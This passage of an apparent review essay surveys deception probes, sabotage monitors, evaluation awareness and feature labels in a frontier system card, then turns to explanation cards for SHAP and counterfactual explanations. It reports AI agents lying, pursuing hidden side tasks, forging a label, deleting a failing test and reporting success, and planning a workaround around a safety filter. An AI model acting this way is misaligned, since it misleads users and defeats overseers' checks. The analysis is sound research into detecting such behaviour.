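| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, including instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the existing probes did worse than guessing on the formatting test. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0.196 on the original role-playing answers. Its makers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own tests, so an evaluator who downloads the probe will be using the reversed direction.

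The new probe was designed to pass the formatting test, so its perfect score there is expected. Its 0.976 on the role-playing answers is more impressive, because its training examples contained no such roles. But passing some checks doesn't guarantee that a probe will pass others. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-playing prompt.

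These scores also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a part. An evaluator who thinks a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying would count many of the new probe's successes as false alarms.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduces the problem to a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either. With rivals they are always opposite:

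$$\text{AUROC for the required answer}=1-\text{AUROC for the truth}$$

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for playing this game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on its conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 at picking out the truth in conversations with rivals. The truth was still readable, since a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity. The first probe's scores had followed the answer the game required (AUROC 0.994). An evaluator who saw only the first probe's result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

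Ordinary validation can miss this mistake. On another model, two probes each classified every unseen conversation with an ally correctly, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Control tasks and random networks wouldn't rule it out either, because they don't separate the truth from the required answer.

The second Gemma probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of conversations may not explain the whole improvement. The secret value was in the prompt, and the probe may have been detecting a copy of it. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which an evaluator may not have if nobody has caught the model lying. The experiment still shows that a very low AUROC doesn't establish that a model is hiding something.

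### Probes that caught sabotage and unspoken lies

Better training examples can make probes much more useful. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a known falsehood. In most conversations, someone follows the assistant's answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The assistant says yes or no, and either reply can be true or false, so the probe can't identify falsehoods from the word alone.

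The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done any such task, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that allowed a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model tested, the share of later steps in sabotage runs that one probe flagged was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share flagged by a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Probes also cost far less to run.

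This is strong evidence that probes can detect sabotage, although the comparison favoured them in some ways. The text monitors weren't given the agent's instructions or reasoning, while the probe used the activity of a model that had received those instructions. A probe that only detected the instructions would still have done badly, because the steps before an agent began its side task counted as harmless. The researchers also set each threshold using the test data, so the 1% rate might not hold on other data.

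Evaluators also inherit the researchers' choice of follow-up question. On BashArena, the researchers asked specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions produced false positives in long runs. Evaluators who don't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may be unable to ask such a specific question.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that no reader could detect from the text. They used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with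 0.908 for the probes. The experiment shows that these lies can be detected, but not that detecting them requires a probe.

One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the goal.

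### What the probe reads and what changes the answer

An accurate probe may still reveal little about what makes a model lie. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a Gemma model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activity into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

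The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's score. Someone who explains a probe by reading the labels of its best-matching features may therefore be describing the probe more than the model.

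Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe did read something the model uses. But the changes didn't make the model honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model. Jayabahu reports a similar gap in the Gemma model trained to lie to rivals. The probe direction that revealed the truth perfectly had almost no effect on the model's answers. Adding it to the model's activity made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

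Such a probe can still work as an alarm, but a developer shouldn't assume that removing whatever it detects will stop the lying.

### A good ranking can still produce mostly false alarms

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents that handle email, shopping and other everyday tasks. They counted a report to the user as deceptive if it was materially misleading given what the agent had seen and done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deleting all the eligible email threads when it had deleted none. A probe for false claims of this kind had an AUROC of 0.979, so it ranked a deceptive transcript above an honest one about 98% of the time.

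However, an alarm's threshold depends on the honest transcripts with the highest scores, and when the allowed false-positive rate is low, a few of these are enough to raise it. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

Suppose a company applies these rates to 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive.

| False-positive rate | Deceptive transcripts caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
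|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 81 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 43 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At the strictest setting, about one alarm in 54 is correct. The probe could still be worthwhile, because the 1,018 transcripts it flags include about 19 deceptive ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. But a transcript without an alarm is only slightly less likely to be deceptive than the average transcript, at about 0.08% compared with 0.1%.

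The calculation is only illustrative, because the paper counts detections per transcript but false alarms per turn, where a turn is one step in the agent's work. Transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest transcripts would contain at least one, or roughly 15,000 in this example. False alarms may cluster in the same transcripts, which would lower that number.

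The detection rates are also rough because the test had only 37 deceptive transcripts. The probe detected 7 of them at the 1% setting, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Even detecting all 37 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 92%.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the scores by replaying Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model's activity. This lets an evaluator monitor a model whose internals are private. But the scores can't reflect anything in Gemini's own activity that left no trace in the transcript, so the result provides little evidence about whether probes can detect unspoken intentions.

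### Does anyone have the right test cases?

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, where a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody has a trusted set of examples of it, and they identify three main problems with existing examples. Without a trusted set, nobody can measure how often a probe would catch strategic deception.

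Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be producing a trained response without intending to mislead. To tell a reflex from deliberate deception, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what its audience believes.

Other examples may be role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, with descriptions of its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins between lines of dialogue. When the researchers asked who had probably written such prompts, the model often named AI safety researchers. It may have been playing a part, with no intention of deceiving anyone.

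A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the MASK roles, telling it to stop nearly always worked. If Gemini has accepted that it is Qwen, saying so is an honest mistake, and a low deception score from a probe is correct.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators in a blinded exercise at the UK AI Security Institute had trouble validating and trusting probe scores.

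One possible reply is to look for known falsehoods and ignore intentions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. This makes examples much easier to collect, although it leaves out true but misleading statements. Smith and colleagues answer that researchers still need to know what the model believes. One example is the hidden-goal model with the AUROC of 0.63, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed it had this goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers couldn't tell from the original score alone whether the probe or the label was wrong.

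Another reply is to rely on models that write out their plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for current models, but written plans can't validate a probe for deception that a model never puts into words. Training a model to hold a known belief doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because someone has to check that the training worked.

*AgentDecept* follows a more practical suggestion and studies what agents do when they have real tasks. In one run, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Users need to know about a false report like this whether it was strategic or careless, and a reviewer can confirm it from the record without determining what the model believed.

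Smith and colleagues also accept that a probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does. A reviewer can often check an alarm against the agent's actions, as with the forged label. But a lack of alarms, like a clean set of heatmaps, is only as reassuring as the method's detection rate, and nobody has established that rate for strategic deception.

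## How do findings about model internals become safety claims?

Most people who want to know whether an AI model is deceptive rely on its system card, or on what others write about the card, rather than running a probe on the model themselves. By the time they read either one, someone has turned a measurement of the network's activity into a statement about what the model noticed, intended or felt, and that statement may go further than the measurement supports.

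Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains two good examples: an estimate that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested, and a set of emotion probes. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking ability, so most readers could not check either finding.

### What the 29% counts

Evaluators worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic looked for this recognition in its automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model into difficult situations. The search had four steps:

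1. An AI judge removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the colon that opens each of its replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write.
3. An "activation verbaliser" turned this activity into a short description. The verbaliser is itself a language model, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained for the job.
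4. The researchers graded each description for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Single replies in audits | 7.6% showed awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous, 83.0% showed none |
| Conversations, as the model saw them | 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | Most showed some awareness |
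| Single replies in Anthropic's internal coding sessions | About 0.3% showed awareness |

The 29% in the card's summary is probably 100% minus the 71.3% in the second row, which is 28.7%. The summary just calls the unit a "transcript". The choice of unit matters a lot because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a sign of awareness. If every reply had an independent 7.6% chance of showing one, 27% of four-reply conversations and 55% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. A critic could accurately quote "most investigations" and a defender "7.6% of replies".

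In the coding sessions, which served as a control, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies, so the verbaliser doesn't seem to mention tests at random. But coding sessions have little in common with the audits. In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and the user tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The verbaliser's output described a safety evaluation. The model may have recognised the test, or the verbaliser may have supplied the idea itself, because a request like that would look like a test to anyone. Anthropic warns that verbalisers can invent details and that spurious signs could be more common in real high-stakes use. A separate linear probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

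Anthropic also examined whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Signs of awareness were especially common when the model faced a shutdown, had a lot of autonomy or came across wrongdoing, but its alignment scores in those scenarios were not obviously different. In a second test, on an earlier version of the model, the researchers suppressed directions in its activity associated with being tested or watched. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with people trying to misuse it, but still less often than two older Claude models. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppressing random directions had weaker effects. The audits therefore probably made the model look a little safer than it was.

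### One number, two conclusions

Anthropic considered the 29% rate low enough to support, along with much other evidence, "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) treated the same number as a warning in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation. They argued that test results are a weaker basis for policy if models can tell when they are being tested. Their argument is sound, and they quoted the figure correctly.

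Verma and Tkeshelashvili's summary table lists the 29% under "Scheming/Deception". This is a misreading, since a model can notice a test without deceiving anyone. They also leave out Anthropic's statement that it "did not observe any obvious differences in the model's alignment evaluation scores" where awareness was most common. The label suits another case in the same row much better, in which the model seemed to plan how to hide something from a grader.

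Established news outlets seem to have paid more attention to other parts of the card. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that the model made headlines for its hacking ability. Mowshowitz also opened his newsletter, *Claude Mythos*, with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. The 29% figure was more likely to reach readers through policy commentary and summaries, where writers can easily repeat a single number without its unit.

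### Whose emotion does an emotion probe detect?

Anthropic built the emotion probes by recording the model's activity on synthetic stories whose characters experience a particular emotion, then extracting a direction associated with that emotion. The researchers then measured how strongly the direction appeared just before and during the model's replies.

When the model answered questions about its own circumstances, the probes gave less negative readings than they had for earlier models. The probes gave strongly negative readings when a user was distressed. In some tests, the model repeatedly failed at a task, and the reading for desperation rose until the model cheated, then fell.

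Anthropic cautions that the probes pick up an emotion concept that applies to any character in the text, including the user or somebody in a story. If a user describes a bereavement, a high reading for sadness may reflect the user's sadness. Anthropic adds that the readings follow the immediate context more than any lasting state. It also does not treat them as evidence about subjective experience "in either direction", so a calm reading is not evidence either that the model feels calm or that it feels nothing.

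Anthropic's welfare assessment still uses the probes, and where they agree with the model's behaviour and its statements about itself, Anthropic counts this as modest evidence that all three track something real about how the model processes its situation. On page 11, the card's introduction concludes from the various methods together that Mythos Preview appears to be "the most psychologically settled model we have trained". The warning about reading the probes as signs of experience is on page 149, so a reader who stops at the introduction could easily take "settled" as a report of how the model feels.

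Anthropic also used the emotion directions to change the model's behaviour. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" in an earlier version made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. *Overview*, a summary of the card on a personal website, reports that "positive emotions make the model act impulsively", whereas Anthropic's sentence begins "Steering with positive-valence emotion vectors". The summary is a misreading because it presents an adjustment to the network, based on characters in stories, as the model's own emotion. Anthropic made this misreading easier by comparing the result to rumination in people with low mood.

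Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) covered the same part of the card but led with a more vivid detail, a psychiatrist's assessment of the model, which the headline called "20 hours of psychiatry". Its opening keeps some distance from Anthropic, with phrases such as "the company says" and "the company claims". In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) left a newer model's welfare findings to the end of the newsletter because they "contained few surprises".

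### How a feature becomes "strategic manipulation"

Mythos Preview's card also relies on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with short labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find matching features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading transcripts. Beside each label, the card shows texts that strongly activate the feature and words that the feature makes more likely, so readers can partly judge the label themselves. Anthropic gives no figure for how well the labels fit in its account of its methods.

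Researchers usually score such labels by how accurately a language model can make predictions from them. In simulation, the model uses a label to predict how active the feature is at every token of a text. In fuzzing, the model is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens fit the label.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the public website Neuronpedia. The software had cut most of the excerpts so that the feature's strongest activity fell on the middle token. Chen's rule answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label or the text. Its balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read both.

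The stored results don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. The margin depends partly on that reconstruction. When he assumed random positions for the marks in the inactive excerpts, the rule scored 88.0%, and its lead could have been due to chance. But a second rule, which didn't depend on those positions because it only counted the marks, scored 96.9%.

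The labels may still be right, and the language models may not have used the shortcut. They rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also compared one scoring model's results on the stored excerpts and on new excerpts cut at random positions, and did not find that the shortcut had changed which features scored best. On the new excerpts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the features' real activity. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, the correlation fell to 0.013. So the labels contained real information, but a high score on the original data was poor evidence of it. Anthropic's features come from a far larger model and a different pipeline, so their labels could be better or worse than these.

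### What an active feature supports

Anthropic used the features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. For each feature, the software flagged transcripts in which the feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers had to discard groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing a story about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and reviewed the worst by hand.

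In one surviving transcript, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. The transcript records the search, so readers can confirm it. But Anthropic chose its published examples because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often activation of the feature accompanies manipulation.

Someone who sees only a feature's label might also imagine something much worse than what happened. Anthropic asked the model to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the exercise left it with no tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. As it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as moral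 could teach it bad habits.

An active feature may even inhibit the behaviour its label describes. In one session, an earlier version of the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from another program's memory. The researchers reran the session while changing the strength of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Weakening the feature reduced the search for credentials, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so weak activation can lead the model to consider the action and strong activation can trigger a refusal.

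Each stronger claim about an active feature therefore needs more evidence.

| Claim about an active "strategic manipulation" feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activity resembles activity on texts about manipulation | The label predicts new examples much better than a label taken from another feature |
| It concerns something the model itself is doing | No story, quotation or other person's conduct in the transcript explains it |
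| It contributed to the action | The action changes when researchers strengthen or weaken the feature |
| The model meant to deceive somebody | The model adapts its behaviour to what its audience believes |

Anthropic's summary sometimes makes claims from further down this table than its detailed analysis does. The summary describes three cover-ups by earlier versions of the model and concludes from the active features that those versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The detailed section returns to one of these cases, in which a safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a workaround that left the permission for the user to add. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic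 concludes there that the features indicate that the model is circumventing a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong".

The summary's wording fits another of the three cases better. In that case, the model had accidentally seen the answer to a problem and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. But it had written out that reasoning in plain words, so the features added little to what a reader could learn from the transcript. Verma and Tkeshelashvili follow Anthropic's summary closely when they call the cover-ups a "clear sign" that harmful acts and awareness of their impropriety can occur together, so the overstatement about the safety filter began in the card.

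### Do the caveats last?

In June, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. The announcement described the level of misaligned behaviour in the automated alignment assessment as low and referred readers to the system card for details. Its paragraph on alignment doesn't mention that a model may recognise when it is being assessed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer document published in August, kept the caveat. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and gives the alignment assessment as one of four reasons, but lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because of recent disclosures of incidents during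 cybersecurity evaluations. The overall judgement changed because of evidence about what models had done, not a new finding about their internals.

By November Anthropic had changed what it measured. An investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

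The 43% and April's 29% are based on different criteria, so they don't show that awareness rose by half. April's figure counted any sign of unspoken awareness, while the later one is stricter because it requires a link to a choice. The other three models make a better comparison, and they also suggest an increase.

cheema finds the wording of the results confusing and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is the more serious problem for a reader. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise accept, or play along with a scenario that it would take seriously in real use. The 43% doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't tell a reader whether the audits make the model look too safe or too dangerous.

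An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the effect directly, without looking inside the model. It gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work this out. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a newer model's good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use.

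### Alarm and reassurance

People who want developers to examine their models' internals argue that a capable, deceptive model could give the answers its evaluators hoped for but would be less able to disguise the internal activity that produced them. A safe model and a dangerous one might also pass the same tests, and then evaluators could tell them apart only by their internals.

Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros or scripts. The model used macros anyway and added a line of code whose only function was to declare that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbaliser, a tool that translates the model's activations into text, described a trick to get past automated checks. Anthropic did not test whether these considerations affected the output. The finding is still useful as a warning, because a reviewer can open the script and see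 both the macros and the false declaration. Anthropic also sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features.

Sceptics within interpretability research reply that the faults of behavioural tests don't make internal tests reliable. SAEs leave out part of a network's activity, and researchers rarely have a known correct answer to check their tools against, so they can't easily tell whether the tools are improving. A model may also contain a long tail of untidy, special-purpose rules alongside the parts that researchers can describe. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to decide whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model was enough. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its activity so that the tools give false results.

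This is an argument against relying on interpretability for near-certainty, especially about systems much more capable than people. The sceptics still want to use interpretability. Probes take little enough compute to run constantly, and can trigger a more demanding check when they flag something. Odd internal findings can also suggest explanations that researchers then test by other means. The sceptics are less sure about future tools than present ones, since AI systems may soon do much of the research.

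A second check adds less when it misses the same models as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and a check of model internals catches half of all dangerous models. If the two fail independently, 10 get past both. If the internals check misses the same 20, it adds nothing. Before Anthropic allowed its staff to use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours on about a dozen kinds of checks. These included behavioural audits, one version of which suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness. The audits missed the worst behaviour with and without this suppression, and Anthropic found it only by monitoring the model in everyday use.

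The two sides come closest to agreeing about alarms, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. As with deception probes, the absence of an alarm is only as reassuring as the tool's detection rate.

In one of Anthropic's own cases, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature that showed awareness of a grader. They suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one, and accepted the verbaliser's description.

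That was a reasonable judgement, but the verbaliser can also miss unspoken awareness, and Anthropic took it as reassuring that the tool reported none in 71% of the audit conversations. The researchers read its descriptions only at the start of each reply and did not report how often it detects awareness that is present. If it detected half of the conversations with unspoken awareness and raised no false alarms, the true share of such conversations would be about 57%.

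## What should tools and their documentation do differently?

A SHAP chart usually leaves out the reference group, how much the scores would vary between runs, and what the model would predict if an input changed. The software could calculate and display all three. Someone who misreads a score needs different help from someone who accepts it without thinking, so these additions may prevent some mistakes but not others.

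### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions it supports. In their first example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, a similar case that the model would have decided differently. She would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

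Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but the bank has confirmed neither. The counterfactual shows only that the model would approve one exact combination of age, income and balance. A complex model can approve that combination and refuse others close to it.

The bank can check this, although the applicant can't. If the bank's model is a decision tree, the software follows the branches to the approved case and collects the conditions along the way, such as "savings above 100". The model approves everyone who meets all of these conditions. The software can also find other refused applicants who would meet them after the same change. It then puts the results into a text template.

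One card, based on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds four statements:

- The advice holds as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks in savings and doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Other changes, such as a new job or another dependant, may alter the decision.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

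Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could lose them the loan. Another card, for a model that predicts income, advises someone to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but the advice holds only if the person's education doesn't go beyond a master's.

The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. On a chart of many patients, the SHAP values for age rise as patients get older, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were 53. In one of the paper's examples, the chart rose this way, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised the age. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, which a chart for age doesn't show.

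The software prepares this card in four steps:

1. It finds the 50 most similar patients, whose values define a local region. In one card, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160.
2. It plots each patient's SHAP value for age and fits a line through the points.
3. It varies each patient's age within the region, keeps everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes.
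4. It draws dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes.

The doctor can use the chart to estimate how the prediction would change with age if the dotted lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

The two cards offer different levels of assurance. The loan card's guarantee covers every possible applicant in the region, but it comes from a single decision tree and lapses if the bank changes its model. The dotted lines on the SHAP card come from the 50 patients the software tried, so another patient in the region could fall outside them. The SHAP card also doesn't show causes, so a doctor could read it correctly and still be wrong to think that correcting a patient's low potassium will prevent gangrene.

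Günther and colleagues want to move responsibility from the user of an explanation to its provider, who has the model and can run these checks. They suggest that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to give organisations using a high-risk system the information needed to interpret its output. A bank could then use the card when giving a refused applicant the explanation that Article 86 requires. These are proposals, and the technical standards that providers will mostly rely on to comply are still being developed.

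The paper leaves testing the cards on users to future work. The loan card is easy to read, but the SHAP card adds a fitted line and two dotted lines to a type of chart that many trained people already misread. The researchers say they would welcome a simpler design.

Boggust and colleagues proposed saliency cards, a related idea for images, in 2023. These cards describe and compare saliency methods, which helps an analyst choose one. An explanation card covers a particular result, so a doctor can learn from it that the chart for this patient is unreliable.

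### When an explanation adds no information

The cards grew out of a theoretical result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the prediction itself. They begin with every model the reader considers possible that would give the observed prediction. Then they keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less flexible:

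$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

Here *R*ₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can match random labels on *n* cases. The explanation "You got a score of 0.1 because the model gave you 0.1" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no models.

SHAP values are also uninformative if the reader knows that the model is a decision tree but not how deep it can be. A deep enough tree can give each case its own branch, so whatever the model predicts for a sample of other applicants, some tree makes those predictions and still gives the applicant being explained the same SHAP values. The SHAP values become informative if the reader knows the tree's maximum depth. Gradient explanations are informative if the reader knows limits on how steeply the model's output can change and how quickly that slope can vary.

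SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, which it describes exactly. In such a model, the SHAP value for an applicant's income is the height of the income curve at that income, minus the curve's average. If the curve can take any shape, its height at one point reveals little about the rest. The software can avoid this problem by showing the whole curve.

Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends partly on what the reader knows. Every real decision tree has a maximum depth, so a lender could make its explanations more informative just by publishing that depth. But Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave it to later work to measure how much the reader learns. A limit of three levels and a limit of 300 both make SHAP informative in the formal sense, though the second would hardly help a loan applicant.

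A provider can also make SHAP values informative by guaranteeing that they are stable, meaning that each one changes by no more than a stated tolerance within a region around the applicant. For a model whose scores run from 0 to 1, the paper on explanation cards proves that this is enough if the tolerances ε for the *d* inputs satisfy

$$\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d<\max\{f(x_0),\,1-f(x_0)\}$$

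where *f*(*x*₀) is the applicant's score.

A tool could check stability before displaying anything, but it would need a much stricter limit than this one. Suppose an applicant scores 0.6 and the tolerances add up to 0.5. The explanation passes, yet other applicants in the region could score anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, a total below 0.1 would ensure that everyone in the region gets the same decision. The tool would probably calculate SHAP values for a sample of similar cases and show the chart only if the values stayed within the limit, though the sample could miss a small part of the region where they don't.

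### Explanations written by a language model

People often like reports that language models write from SHAP values. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that such reports increased their trust in a model's reading of heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports improved the cardiologists' diagnoses.

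Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-written explanations lead to better judgements. They used a model that forecasts one French household's weekly electricity use, with explanations of a kind that had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgements across five experiments. They were always given the forecast and the data behind it. The table shows how often they were right.

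| Task | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast responds to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
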